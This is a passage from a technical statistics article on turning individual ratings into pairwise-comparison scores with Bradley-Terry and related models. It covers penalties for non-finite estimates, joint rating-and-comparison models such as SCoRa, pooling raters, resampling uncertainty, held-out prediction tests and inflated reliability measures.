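The same problem probably affected the ultrasound experiment, since Satake and colleagues fitted each participant's outcomes separately. When no finite solution exists, the distances between the raw scores come from a penalty or from where the software stopped.

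### An example with three touches

Suppose a person rates touch A +2, touch B +1 and touch C −1. A and B are one point apart, so the person compares them and picks B. The researcher fills in wins for both A and B over C.

B never loses and C never wins, so no finite solution exists. The minorize-maximize algorithm sets C's strength to zero in the first round, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. The ratio of B's strength to A's is 2 after the first round, 3.2 after the second and 4.5 after the third, then rises by about 1.5 per round. After 100 rounds B is almost 150 times as strong as A, a lead of 5.0 points. After 1,000 rounds on the same data, the lead is 7.3 points.

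Butler and Whelan write that when such a procedure reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that no finite solution exists. Raising the limit or loosening the stopping rule then only produces different arbitrary numbers. They recommend checking for this problem first by finding which items can reach each other through chains of wins. Items that can reach each other in both directions form a group with finite score differences. If chains lead only from one group to another, the fitted probability that an item in the first group beats an item in the second is 1. If no chain connects two items in either direction, the data do not determine the probability that one beats the other.

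For the three touches, this check gives three groups of one item each, in the order B, A, C. Maximum likelihood can provide only that order here. For 15 items the check takes a few thousand elementary steps, so it is worth running on every participant's data.

### Penalties

A penalty makes the scores finite by making extreme values costly. The most common one assumes beforehand that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. This subtracts Σθᵢ²/(2v) from the log-likelihood, and the best scores satisfy

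θᵢ = v × (recorded wins − expected wins).

With v = 1, the scores for the three touches are 0.59 for B, 0 for A and −0.59 for C. B has two wins and 1.41 expected wins, and its score equals the difference, 0.59. With v = 10, the scores are about 1.76 for B, 0 for A and −1.76 for C.

The next table shows the results of several other methods for the same three touches.

| Treatment of the filled-in wins | Penalty | A (+2) | B (+1) | C (−1) | Chance that B beats A |
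|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wins | Normal prior, variance 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 64% |
| Full wins | Normal prior, variance 10 | 0 | 1.76 | −1.76 | 85% |
| Full wins | Normal prior, variance 100 | 0 | 3.39 | −3.39 | 97% |
| Full wins | Half a win added to each side of every pair | 0 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 68% |
| Full wins | choix, alpha = 0.01 | 0.22 | 3.10 | −3.32 | 95% |
| Weight 0.4 | Normal prior, variance 1 | −0.16 | 0.47 | −0.31 | 65% |
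| 0.9 of a win to 0.1 | None | −0.31 | 2.12 | −1.82 | 92% |

All seven fits rank B first and C last, but the chance that B beats A ranges from 64% to 97%. That chance depends on the researcher's settings because one judgment is not enough to determine it.

The weight λ also affects the spacing between scores. At full weight, A's filled-in win over C balances its direct loss to B, so A's score is halfway between those of B and C. At a weight of 0.4, the loss counts more than the win, and A's score is close to C's.

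The method in the last row needs no penalty, because the lower-rated item gets a fraction of a win in every filled-in pair. This satisfies Ford's condition as long as the filled-in pairs connect all the items. However, the spread of the scores depends on the chosen probability of 0.9.

#### Penalties in software

Unlike a normal prior, the alpha setting in choix's spectral algorithm adds a small constant to the rate of moving between any two items. choix's *Notes on Regularization* recommends starting with a small value, such as 0.0001, and increasing it if necessary, but a smaller alpha allows more extreme scores. For the three touches, an alpha of 0.0001 would put B about 15.5 points above C, which implies odds of more than five million to one.

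A copy of the library's tutorial on notebook.community shows how a user would come across the alpha setting. On a small set of comparisons among four items, the program stops with an error after 100 iterations. With alpha set to 0.01, it returns scores from −4.159 to 3.655. That range of 7.8 points corresponds to odds of about 2,500 to 1 that the highest-scored item beats the lowest, and a different alpha would have given a different range.

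Mattos and Ramos use normal priors in their R package bpcs, described in *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package* (2021). They explain that a small standard deviation implies that the items' scores are close together, while a large one allows scores that are very far apart. Large values can also slow the calculation or keep it from converging.

#### Adding wins

Adding a small number of wins, ε, to both sides of a pair also keeps the scores finite. Yan compares two versions of this method on four items. Item 1 beats item 2 in two of three comparisons, item 4 beats item 3 in two of three, and item 1 beats item 4 once. An earlier version adds ε to every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. It ranks the items 1, 2, 4, 3 with ε = 0.1, but 1, 4, 2, 3 with ε = 0.5.

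Yan's version adds ε only to pairs that have been compared. The order stayed at 1, 2, 4, 3 for every value of ε tested from 0.001 to 2, but the distances changed. Item 1 was 2,000 times as strong as item 3 at the lowest value and twice as strong at the highest. The order also stayed the same in Yan's other invented examples. A researcher who leaves skipped pairs blank should therefore add ε only to the compared ones, because otherwise the best and worst items get a fictitious tie.

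#### Choosing the strength

Every penalty affects the estimated scores. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* describes 1,000 simulated studies of six items with equally spaced true scores. Without a penalty, the average estimated distances between items were too large, because unanimous answers put no upper limit on them. Dropping the unanimous pairs made the distances too small. The guide's penalty, based on the distances seen across all compared pairs, reduced the bias. In a related simulation, a normal prior from Tsukida and Gupta's tutorial made the confidence intervals much narrower but introduced a large error.

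A researcher can use the ratings to choose a rough variance for a normal prior. Items spread evenly over the levels from −3 to +3 have a standard deviation of 2 levels. If a pilot suggests that a level is worth about 1 Bradley-Terry point, a variance of 2² = 4 is reasonable. If a level is worth 2 points, the variance should be about 4² = 16. The researcher can then check whether another value better predicts held-out comparisons. The researcher should use the same prior for everyone, report it, and repeat the analysis with a much weaker and a much stronger one to see which conclusions about distances depend on it.

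### Rescaling

Rescaling the three touches' scores to run from 0 to 1 gives B 1, A 0.5 and C 0, whether the prior variance was 1 or 10. A reader cannot tell from these scores that B's chance of beating A was 64% with a variance of 1 and 85% with a variance of 10. The rescaled scores look more stable than the originals only because rescaling removes the differences in spread that the prior caused.

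Rescaling everyone's scores to run from −3 to +3, as Satake and colleagues did, has the same effect. It also makes every score depend on the best and worst items, whose scores are often the least certain. If a weaker penalty lowers the worst item's score, every item between the two moves up the rescaled range, even if its distance from the best item is unchanged.

Rescaled scores are acceptable for plotting the order and relative spacing of one person's scores. For anything else, the researcher should report the original scores, or at least each person's original range, so that readers can recover the probabilities. For example, a range of 1.18 points means the best item beats the worst about 76% of the time.

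### Modeling ratings as ratings

A researcher can model how people produce ratings instead of turning the ratings into wins. Ye and Doermann combined noisy ratings with comparisons in 2014, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues developed the idea in 2019. Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) extended the 2019 model in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*.

In this model each item has one true quality q, which determines both its ratings and its comparisons. For the comparisons, the model uses Thurstone's normal curve and sets the unit so that a lead of 1 gives a 75% chance of winning. For the ratings, it assumes a straight line:

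a × rating + b = q + error.

The number a converts rating levels into units of quality, b shifts the zero, and c sets the size of the rating error relative to the noise in comparisons. The fit estimates all three together with the qualities. A normal prior keeps the scores finite when answers are unanimous. Mikhailiuk and colleagues used the model to place 4,159 images from four existing datasets on one scale. They combined 571,215 comparisons with 27,676 ratings and estimated separate values of a, b and c for each dataset.

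Each rating now enters the likelihood once, however many pairs the researcher skips. A rating gap of five points is also stronger evidence than a gap of two. The ratings receive less weight if they are noisy, and the researcher does not have to choose λ.

The model can give a different result for the three touches. Suppose one level equals 1 Bradley-Terry point, the error of a rating is 0.64 levels, as in the repeated beauty ratings, and the comparison follows the logistic curve. The scores are then A 1.08, B 0.59 and C −1.67. B's win cuts A's lead from 1 point to 0.49 but doesn't reverse it. B would have to beat A three times to move ahead. If one level equals 2 points, two wins are enough, because the same rating noise is then larger in Bradley-Terry points.

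With conversion, a single comparison decides the order of A and B. This is appropriate if people judge much more accurately when they see both items together. The joint model weights each judgment according to the measured noise of the two tasks, which is more consistent but requires a good estimate of the noise.

#### Estimating the rating noise

If one person rates fifteen items once each, the researcher cannot estimate the noise from those ratings alone. The fit can place every quality exactly on the straight line and shrink the estimated error toward zero, which makes the likelihood grow without limit. The image datasets avoid this because many people rated each image. For a single person, the researcher should estimate the error size from repeated ratings or a pilot and keep it fixed during the fit.

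The formula that Mikhailiuk and colleagues published for the rating error also needs a correction. Its probabilities for all possible ratings add up to 1/a instead of 1, so fitting it as printed favors ever smaller values of a, which squeeze all the scores together. Multiplying the formula by a fixes this.

#### A Bradley-Terry version

Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *LEHA-CVQAD*, adapted the model to Bradley-Terry for 6,240 compressed video clips. They collected comparisons before ratings, the reverse of selective comparison. People made about 1.8 million comparisons, all between versions of the same source video. The researchers then chose the best, middle and worst version in each group, and 1,496 people rated these clips and the originals on a 21-point scale. The ratings connect the different videos, since the comparisons only order versions of the same one.

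Gushchin and colleagues replace the normally distributed error with a Gumbel error, because the difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. They also set the unit so that an item that leads by 1 has a 75% chance of winning the comparison. One of their units therefore equals ln 3 (about 1.10) units on the ordinary Bradley-Terry scale.

The Gumbel distribution makes large errors more likely above the true value than below it. This is harmless in comparisons, where only the difference matters, but questionable for ratings, especially of good clips that are already near the top of the scale. Gushchin and colleagues also describe a personal bias for each rater, but their printed likelihood omits it. Their formula for the rating error must be multiplied by a² to be a proper probability.

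#### Binomial ratings

In *Methods for the Statistical Analysis of Preferences*, Pearce (2023) argues that converting between ratings and rankings is generally a poor choice because it distorts or discards data. Pearce proposes two joint models of ratings and rankings, one of which also accepts pairwise comparisons. Both models treat a rating from 0 to M as the number of successes in M independent trials. They allow a person's ratings to contradict their ranking because each has its own random error.

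The binomial distribution fixes the rating noise in advance, so this approach requires no separate estimate of it. On a seven-level scale, M is 6, and the standard deviation for an item in the middle is √(6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.22 levels. That is almost twice the 0.64 levels found for repeated beauty ratings. If raters are as consistent as they were in those ratings, the model gives their ratings too little weight.

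### SCoRa

SCoRa, short for Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings, treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Benefits of Diversity*. The imaginary item's score, θ₀, is a threshold that the model learns from the data. Items above it tend to get favorable ratings and items below it unfavorable ones. The probability of a rating t for item i is proportional to

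g(t) × exp(t × (θᵢ − θ₀)).

The function g, called the root law, describes how often each rating occurs for an item exactly at the threshold θ₀. Comparisons follow the same formula, with the other item's score in place of θ₀. If the only outcomes are a win (+½) and a loss (−½), and both are equally likely when the items have equal scores, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The earlier models are approximately special cases in which the root law for ratings is a normal distribution.

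The difference θᵢ − θ₀ shows whether people judged an item favorably, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry score does not, so researchers should report this difference rather than θᵢ alone. In the basic version of the model, θ₀ equals the negative of the sum of all item scores times the ratio of the two prior variances, so the priors alone determine where zero falls on the scale.

Fageot and colleagues use the normal priors on the scores and the threshold to prove that SCoRa always has exactly one solution. The data alone may not determine the scores, however. If an item receives the top rating every time and wins every comparison, only the prior limits its score, just as with converted wins.

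Fageot and colleagues also prove that raising one of an item's existing ratings never lowers its score relative to the threshold. Adding a new rating raises this relative score only if the new rating is higher than the model's expected rating. If the expected rating is 2, a new rating of 1 lowers the item's relative score. They also show that adding, removing or changing one judgment can move the scores only by a limited amount, which protects against careless answers. The limit is tighter when the prior is stronger.

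#### Coding the ratings

The numbers used to code the ratings strongly affect how much a rating counts relative to a comparison. For an item at the threshold, the information in one rating equals the variance of t. If the seven levels are equally likely and coded from −3 to +3, the variance is 4. A comparison between two equal items, coded ±½, has a variance of 0.25, so one rating counts as much as 16 comparisons. Coding the same levels from −1 to +1 reduces the variance to 0.44, so one rating counts as much as 1.8 comparisons.

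The coding of the ratings can affect which item ranks first. When two items have the same number of ratings and are compared only with each other, SCoRa orders them by the sum of their ratings and comparison outcomes. In the example of the three touches, whole-number coding gives sums of 2 − ½ for A and 1 + ½ for B, so they tie at 1.5. With coding from −1 to +1, the sums are 0.17 for A and 0.83 for B, so B ranks first. A researcher can estimate a suitable scale from repeated ratings or choose the one that best predicts held-out comparisons.

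### Choosing between conversion and a joint model

| | Conversion to wins | Straight-line rating model | SCoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information taken from the ratings | Order, plus a threshold for skipping pairs | Order and distance | Order and distance |
| Uses of each rating | One for every skipped pair with that item | One | One |
| Main assumption | Skipped outcomes are certain and independent | Levels are equally far apart and equally noisy | The coding and root law fit the raters |
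| Strict and lenient raters | Differences cancel within each person | Need a shift for each rater | Need a threshold for each rater |
| Finite scores | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed if every item has a rating and the noise is fixed | Guaranteed by the prior |

Conversion is more robust to an uneven scale than the straight-line model, which treats every step as equal. If a person treats the step from +2 to +3 as far larger than the step from 0 to +1, the filled-in wins are still correct as long as the order is. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tried several curves and found a straight line adequate for image quality, but they looked at average ratings, and one person's scale may be much less regular.

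The straight-line model also handles ratings at the ends of the scale poorly. If a person would have rated a touch +5 but the scale stops at +3, the model still treats the +3 as an ordinary measurement, which pulls the touch's score down. Direct comparisons between touches at the top level can only partly correct this.

All the models assume that ratings and comparisons measure the same quality, and that their errors are independent given the true scores. If a person remembers giving both touches a rating of +1 and tries to stay consistent when comparing them, the errors are no longer independent. Using the ratings to choose the pairs is not a problem in a joint model, because the model's data include those ratings.

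A joint model is the better choice for a study with many raters or repeated ratings, since it avoids both reusing single ratings and filling in overconfident wins. When a few people each rate every item once, the rating noise is hard to estimate, and conversion with audited probabilities is easier to carry out and explain. Fitting both is also useful because it identifies pairs whose order depends on the method, and these pairs need more direct comparisons.

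### Pooling raters

Researchers can fit each person's data separately, as Satake and colleagues did, or estimate one set of scores for everyone. Pooling everyone's data largely solves the problem of infinite scores, because people disagree. If one person rates A two points above B and another rates B two points above A, A and B each get a filled-in win over the other.

Pooled scores describe the choices of a mixed group, not the preferences of a typical member. Suppose A leads B by 2 points for half of the people, and the other half are indifferent. The first half choose A 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so A wins 69% of all comparisons. That win rate corresponds to a pooled lead of 0.80 points, which is less than the average lead of 1 point.

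Averaging individual scores after rescaling them has a different drawback, because mild preferences then count as much as strong ones.

A hierarchical model is a compromise. It splits person k's score for item i into a group score and a personal deviation:

θᵢₖ = μᵢ + δᵢₖ.

Each person's deviations from the group's scores come from a normal distribution with variance τ². If τ² is zero, everyone has the same scores, and if it is very large, the result is close to fitting each person separately. In between, the penalty pulls a person's scores toward the group's scores instead of toward zero. An item that one person always prefers then gets a finite score that reflects how others judged it. Mattos and Ramos's package includes hierarchical models.

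A single set of group scores works best when people vary around a shared opinion. If there are several camps, the group score may lie between them and match nobody's opinion. Pearce's model for comparisons and ratings can estimate how many groups there are and what each prefers. With ten participants, looking at the separate fits is more realistic than estimating groups.

### Ties in the fit

Butler and Whelan write that counting a tie as half a win for each item can work well for estimating strengths, although it violates the model's assumption of two possible outcomes. This method is less suitable for estimating probabilities. In the simulations in *A practical guide*, half-wins narrowed the intervals but made the distances too small, and the added error outweighed the gain.

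Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third outcome. The probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportions

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. For a given ν, ties are most likely between equally strong items. When there is no tie, each item's chance of winning is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If two items are equally strong and ν is 0.5, 20% of their comparisons are expected to end in a tie.

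If the researcher includes filled-in wins when estimating ν, the estimate will be too low, because the fit treats each one as a comparison in which a person could have declared a tie but didn't. It is better to estimate ν from the direct comparisons alone and keep it fixed in the full fit.

Half-wins can also hide a violation of Ford's condition. If the researcher gives half-wins to equally rated items that nobody compared, all items at that rating level appear to have beaten each other. The differences within the level are then finite, although they reflect no judgment beyond the ratings. Differences between levels are still finite only if some lower-rated items beat higher-rated ones.

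### Uncertainty

Most software calculates standard errors from the curvature of the log-likelihood, a method that assumes every record is a separate judgment. Including every record four times would halve the standard errors without adding any information. Filled-in wins also make the standard errors too small, because many of them come from the same rating. Lowering λ widens the intervals, but no single value of λ makes them correct for every item.

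Bayesian intervals have the same problem. The bpcs package gives a range of plausible values for each score and rank, but it counts filled-in wins as real comparisons if the researcher enters them that way.

In a study with many raters, it is better to resample people than records:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
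2. Keep all the ratings and direct comparisons of each selected person together.
3. Fill in the skipped pairs and fit the scores with the same weight and penalty as in the main analysis.
4. Repeat this at least 500 times and take the middle 95% of the results for each score.

Some samples will have no finite solution even if the full data do, so the penalty must be included from the start. In the simulations in *A practical guide*, resampling observers gave intervals of the right width on average, but in a single study the interval could be clearly too wide or too narrow, especially with few observers. With ten raters, the interval can show that the uncertainty is large but can't measure it precisely.

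Intervals for single scores are also a poor guide to differences. In an example from the guide, two scores have variances of 0.431 and 0.683 and a covariance of 0.486. The variance of their difference is

0.431 + 0.683 − 2 × 0.486 = 0.142,

which gives a standard error of 0.38. Ignoring the covariance would give 1.06, nearly three times as much. The scores move together because comparisons link them, so two items may differ clearly even if their intervals overlap. The researcher should calculate each difference of interest within every resample and take the interval from those values. The same resamples also show how often each item finishes first, which is what matters when a study has to pick one winner.

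A strong penalty narrows the intervals by pulling every resampled score toward the same place. If the three touches came from ten people who all gave identical answers, every resample would be identical and the intervals would have zero width, even though the distances would still depend entirely on the penalty. A table of scores under several penalties shows this uncertainty, which resampling does not measure.

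When the scores come from one person, the researcher has no other raters to resample. The researcher can instead simulate new ratings by adding realistic errors, as described for the filled-in wins, and should also simulate new direct comparisons from the fitted probabilities. If the new ratings change which pairs are close enough to compare, the simulation has to generate answers for those pairs too. Keeping the original direct answers fixed would ignore the chance that the person picks differently next time, which may be almost 50% for close pairs.

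## Testing whether the combined scores are better than the ratings

A fit can converge and give narrow intervals even when its scores are no better than the original ratings. Direct comparisons take people time, so the combined scores should predict something better than the ratings alone do. Correlations with the pre-ratings, such as those in the ultrasound experiment, can't show this because the pre-ratings are part of the scores. A better test is to leave some judgments out of the fit and see how well the scores predict them.

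### The light-field study

Mahmoudpour and colleagues ran such a test in a study for JPEG Pleno, a family of standards for light fields and similar images. They made 144 degraded versions of eight scenes. Compression alone degraded 80 of them. For the other 64, software removed some viewpoints before compression and reconstructed them afterwards.

Fifty viewers, 20 at one laboratory and 30 at another, rated each version against the original as the same, slightly worse, worse or much worse. In a second session of about 25 minutes, they compared versions of the same scene that shared one of the two middle ratings. They made 9,378 comparisons, about 188 per person.

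Mahmoudpour and colleagues combined the two kinds of data with the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the normal-curve counterpart of Bradley-Terry:

P(i beats j) = Φ(qᵢ − qⱼ).

Here q is an item's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item that scores 1 higher than another has an 84% chance of winning, compared with 73% in the Bradley-Terry model. The original has a score of 0, so the other scores measure quality relative to it.

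The main test left out one viewer at a time and predicted that viewer's choices from the other 49 viewers' data. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual choices, and values closer to zero are better. A second test used three sets of scores to predict the comparisons from the first laboratory.

| Comparisons to predict | Source of the scores | Log-likelihood | Average per comparison |
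|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,378, leaving out one viewer at a time | Ratings and comparisons | −9,961 | −1.062 |
| All 9,378, leaving out one viewer at a time | Ratings alone | −10,534 | −1.123 |
| 3,545 from laboratory 1 | Laboratory 1, ratings and comparisons | −3,608 | −1.018 |
| 3,545 from laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2, ratings and comparisons | −3,750 | −1.058 |
| 3,545 from laboratory 1 | Laboratory 1, ratings alone | −3,968 | −1.119 |

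In all eight scenes, the combined scores predicted the missing viewers' choices better than the ratings alone did. Scores from the second laboratory even predicted the first laboratory's choices better than the first laboratory's own ratings did.

The two laboratories' combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.943, which shows that the procedure is repeatable. Mahmoudpour and colleagues don't give the correlation for ratings alone, so it's unclear whether the comparisons made the procedure repeatable. A high correlation was also easier to reach because the versions ranged from nearly perfect to badly damaged, and because the researchers had removed viewers whose ratings or comparisons agreed poorly with everyone else's.

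Mahmoudpour and colleagues also compared the scores with 17 software measures of image quality. They took 1,150 image pairs that viewers had compared directly and checked how well the differences in each measure matched the differences in people's scores. For all 17 measures, the rank correlation was higher with the combined scores than with the ratings alone, but the average gain was only 0.011. The 17 results are not independent, since they all use the same images and human scores.

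The study also doesn't control for time. The combined scores used two sessions of judgments, while the ratings used only one. A second session of ratings would probably have improved the predictions too, so we can't tell from the results whether pairwise comparisons are a better use of the extra 25 minutes than more ratings.

### Worse than a coin flip

Mahmoudpour and colleagues compare the two sets of scores with each other but not with a coin flip, which would have a log-likelihood of ln 0.5, or −0.693, per comparison and about −6,500 over 9,378 comparisons. The combined scores did about 3,460 points worse than a coin flip, and the ratings alone did about 4,030 points worse.

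Overconfident scores can perform poorly at this even if their order is mostly right. The next table shows the average per comparison when the scores are in the right order but exaggerate the differences on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| Share of people who choose the better item | Correct differences | Differences doubled | Differences tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.673 | −0.692 | −0.746 |
| 70% | −0.611 | −0.677 | −0.838 |
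| 80% | −0.500 | −0.615 | −0.847 |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.452 | −0.661 |

Even perfect scores predict close pairs only slightly better than a coin flip. If people split 60 to 40, the best possible average is only 0.02 above the coin flip's −0.693. To produce the light-field result of −1.06, the Thurstone scores would have to exaggerate differences much more than the table shows. They would have to overstate them about 5.5 times if every pair split 60 to 40, or about 3.5 times if every pair split 70 to 30. Less exaggeration would be enough if the scores also put some pairs in the wrong order.

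A change of units could in principle produce the same result. Mahmoudpour and colleagues mention converting the scores to a range from 0 to 3, but only for a plot of their distribution. They describe no rescaling before the likelihood calculation, so they appear to have used the model's own units for the combined scores. Units are a bigger problem for the ratings, because in the test between laboratories they are averages on the four-level scale, and there is no reason for one level to equal one Thurstone unit. Some of the improvement over ratings may therefore come from more suitable units rather than a better order.

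The first laboratory's scores did worse than a coin flip even on the comparisons used to fit them, which gives a clue about the cause. A maximum-likelihood fit to those comparisons alone could not have done worse than the coin flip's −0.693, which it could get by making all the scores equal. Other data must have pulled the scores apart. Only 14% of the first laboratory's records for pairs of degraded versions were direct comparisons. The rest came from the ratings, mostly as full wins or ties.

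This fits the earlier suggestion that filled-in records stretched the scores, but the published figures aren't enough to prove it. Differences between viewers would add to the effect. If 15 viewers rate A above B and five rate them equal, only those five compare the pair, and their choices will probably split more evenly than the whole group's would.

A researcher can separate order from spread by adding one number, c, to the prediction:

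P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The researcher chooses c using some of the held-out comparisons and tests it on the rest. A value near 1 means the spread is about right, 0.25 means the differences are four times too large, and 0 makes every prediction a coin flip. If the ratings get their own value of c, any remaining advantage of the combined scores doesn't come from a difference in units. Reporting how often the higher-scored item won is also useful, since this percentage doesn't depend on the spread.

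### Starting a study from ratings

Ling and colleagues tested a different benefit of ratings, their use early in a study to choose which comparisons to collect. In one of their four datasets, the first scores were much closer to the reference when the method started from ratings.

The datasets cover 84 artificially generated views of three scenes, 36 videos rated for visual comfort, 235 degraded images, and 48 versions of streaming videos. None has a known true order, so Ling and colleagues used the results from all observers as the reference. They then replayed the comparison process 100 times and measured how quickly the scores approached that reference.

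This test can show how soon a small sample agrees with the full dataset, but it can't reveal an error that both share. If viewers consistently rate sharp images too high, scores from the small sample and the full dataset will both contain that error, so comparing them won't expose it.

Another of their tests is even more circular. They fitted three models to all the data and checked how often the fitted scores agreed with the majority outcome for each pair in the same data. Their own model, which gives every item its own noise level, agreed in 96.0% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. Bradley-Terry was at most 0.35 percentage points lower, and on one dataset the two were equal. Their model has about twice as many parameters as Bradley-Terry, so it should fit the data at least slightly better, and its higher agreement is little evidence of how well it predicts new judgments.

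Ling and colleagues also ran a simulation with known true scores for 60 items, spread at random between 1 and 5. Their model reached a rank correlation of about 0.97 after 15 rounds of 1,770 comparisons each, the number of possible pairs. The standard Thurstone model needed 40 rounds, and Bradley-Terry never got above 0.90 in 50 rounds.

The Bradley-Terry result is suspiciously low. Fifty rounds produce 88,500 comparisons, and if these were spread evenly across all pairs, counting each item's wins should give a correlation above 0.99. The ceiling probably reflects how the simulation selected pairs or fitted the model. The simulation also compares only statistical models, so it doesn't test whether comparisons improve on ratings.

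### Simulated mixtures of ratings and comparisons

Fageot and colleagues simulated studies with a fixed budget and varied the share used for comparisons. They used SCoRa, their joint model of ratings and comparisons, on 100 items with known true scores.

In the first simulations, a rating and a comparison each counted as one judgment, the program chose items and pairs at random, and accuracy was the ordinary correlation with the true scores. Studies with only ratings, only comparisons or half of each did almost equally well at every total from 10 to 100,000 judgments. Comparisons alone did slightly better, and mixing the two had no advantage.

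Fageot and colleagues then changed several conditions at once:

- The accuracy measure gave much more weight to items with high true scores.
- The true scores came from a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few items were far better than the rest.
- Ratings came first, and the program then favored pairs in which both items seemed good.
- A comparison cost more than a rating, eight times as much in the most favorable case.

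In that case, items also belonged to five groups that affected their scores, and each rating was only favorable or unfavorable. With a budget of 100,000, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 with either kind of judgment alone and over 0.9 with a mixture of the two. Accuracy hardly changed as long as each kind received at least 10% of the budget.

The improvement makes sense because a favorable rating cannot distinguish a good item from an excellent one. When nearly all the ratings of two items are favorable, more ratings add little information, and comparing the items directly is much more informative. Seven-level ratings would have less of this problem, unless most of the good items receive the top level.

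The simulation's budget was far larger than is usual in a human study. An even split allowed 500 ratings of each item and 6,250 comparisons, or 125 per item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that getting several independent ratings of one item from the same person seems unrealistic. The simulated answers also followed SCoRa's assumptions about errors, and real people's answers may not.

Part of the gain may come from choosing the pairs well rather than from combining ratings with comparisons. A study that spent its whole budget on comparisons had no earlier ratings to guide its choice of pairs. Fageot and colleagues addressed this in another simulation, where the first stage could use comparisons instead of ratings. When the budget was 10,000, ratings had five levels, and each comparison used three times as much of the budget as a rating, the best result still came from starting with ratings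 and splitting the budget about equally between ratings and comparisons.

The accuracy measure also has a problem. It weights each item by exp(true score), and among 100 scores from the distribution used in the simulations, the highest usually has more than a hundred times the weight of the second highest. The printed formula would therefore give a value close to 1 whenever the top item's estimated score is positive, which even ratings alone should achieve. The published values near 0.6 suggest that the simulations used a somewhat different formula. The combined scores are plausibly better than the ratings, but the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

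Another difference from selective comparison is that the rule for choosing pairs favors good items whether or not their ratings are close. The simulations therefore support using ratings to guide comparisons when the top items matter most, but they don't test filling in the skipped pairs.

### Inflated reliability

Many studies of comparative judgment, the use of pairwise comparisons to grade work such as essays, report a single number called scale separation reliability. It estimates what share of the variation in the scores is real:

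reliability = (S² − E) / S².

S² is the variance of the estimated scores, and E is the average of their squared standard errors. If a method spreads the scores out without increasing the standard errors in proportion, reliability goes up even though the scores are no more accurate. With standard errors of 1, for example, reliability is 0.56 when the scores' standard deviation is 1.5 and 0.95 when it is 4.5.

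Adaptive selection causes this kind of stretching. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

Pairing items with similar records removes many of the results that would expose a random ranking. Suppose four equally good essays are compared in two rounds, with a coin flip deciding each comparison. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive schedule then pairs the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. One essay always finishes with two wins and another with two losses, and the results always fit a consistent ranking. If the second round instead pairs A with D and B with C, there is a one-in-four chance that B and D both win. Every essay then has one win and one loss, which correctly suggests that they are equal.

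Hamilton and Tawn (2024) describe the same effect in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* for essays that really are strong. When two of them are compared, one has to win, and the model gives it a very high score for beating a strong opponent. Enough repeated comparisons would correct this, but most studies include only a few per item.

Hamilton and Tawn also reanalyzed Bramley and Vitello's 2019 study of 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that students in England take at about 16. Examiners compared the essays once with an adaptive schedule (14.4 judgments per essay) and once with random pairs (13.3 judgments per essay). The examiners in the adaptive study also compared almost all pairs within a subset of 20 essays. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores under different penalties.

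| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | No result | 1.52 |
| Based on each essay's share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Small win added in both directions for every pair, total 0.3 per essay | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same, total 0.5 per essay | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive scores were three times as spread out as those from all the data, although both sets described the same essays. The reported reliability was also higher for the adaptive data alone than for all the data, which makes no sense if reliability measures accuracy.

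The penalty in the second row is the default in software that many researchers use. It pulls an essay's score toward the middle if the essay has won much more or much less than half of its comparisons. With adaptive selection, strong and weak essays both win about half of their comparisons, so this penalty has little effect. The penalty that adds small wins to every pair worked better because it depends on how far apart the estimated scores are.

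This adds very little to each pair, though it seems to contradict Yan's advice to add wins only to pairs that people have compared. With 150 essays and a total of 0.3 wins added per essay, each pair gets about 0.002 of a win in each direction. In Yan's example, the order changed when the added amount rose from 0.1 to 0.5 of a win.

#### What this means for selective comparison

If the ratings determine all the pairs before the first comparison, earlier wins cannot influence which items are compared next, so selective comparison avoids the problem with adaptive schedules. The adaptive methods described earlier, including those that choose pairs by expected information gain, have this problem.

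But filled-in wins can inflate reliability in another way. Suppose someone rates 15 items at random, spreading the ratings evenly over seven levels, and people then split evenly in every direct comparison. With full wins filled in for gaps of two or more, the formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.8, although the scores contain no information about the items. The formula counts the 68 filled-in outcomes as independent evidence, even though they all come from the same 15 random ratings.

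Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analyzed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They consider scale separation reliability a usable substitute for agreement between raters if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Both recommendations are for scales made from comparisons, so filled-in wins should not count toward the ten, and a reliability of 0.8 or more means little if the fit includes them.

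Split-half reliability is a safer measure for a pooled study. The researcher randomly divides the raters into two groups, fits scores for each group separately, and correlates the two sets, then repeats this with many different divisions. Each rater's ratings and comparisons have to stay in the same group. If wins filled in from the same ratings went into both halves, the halves would agree partly because they shared data. Even a proper split measures only repeatability, since both groups may have the same bias.

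### Checks for a new study

The order of the following checks matters because precise estimates of the scores' reliability are of little use if the scores can't predict new comparisons better than the ratings can.

#### Hold out comparisons

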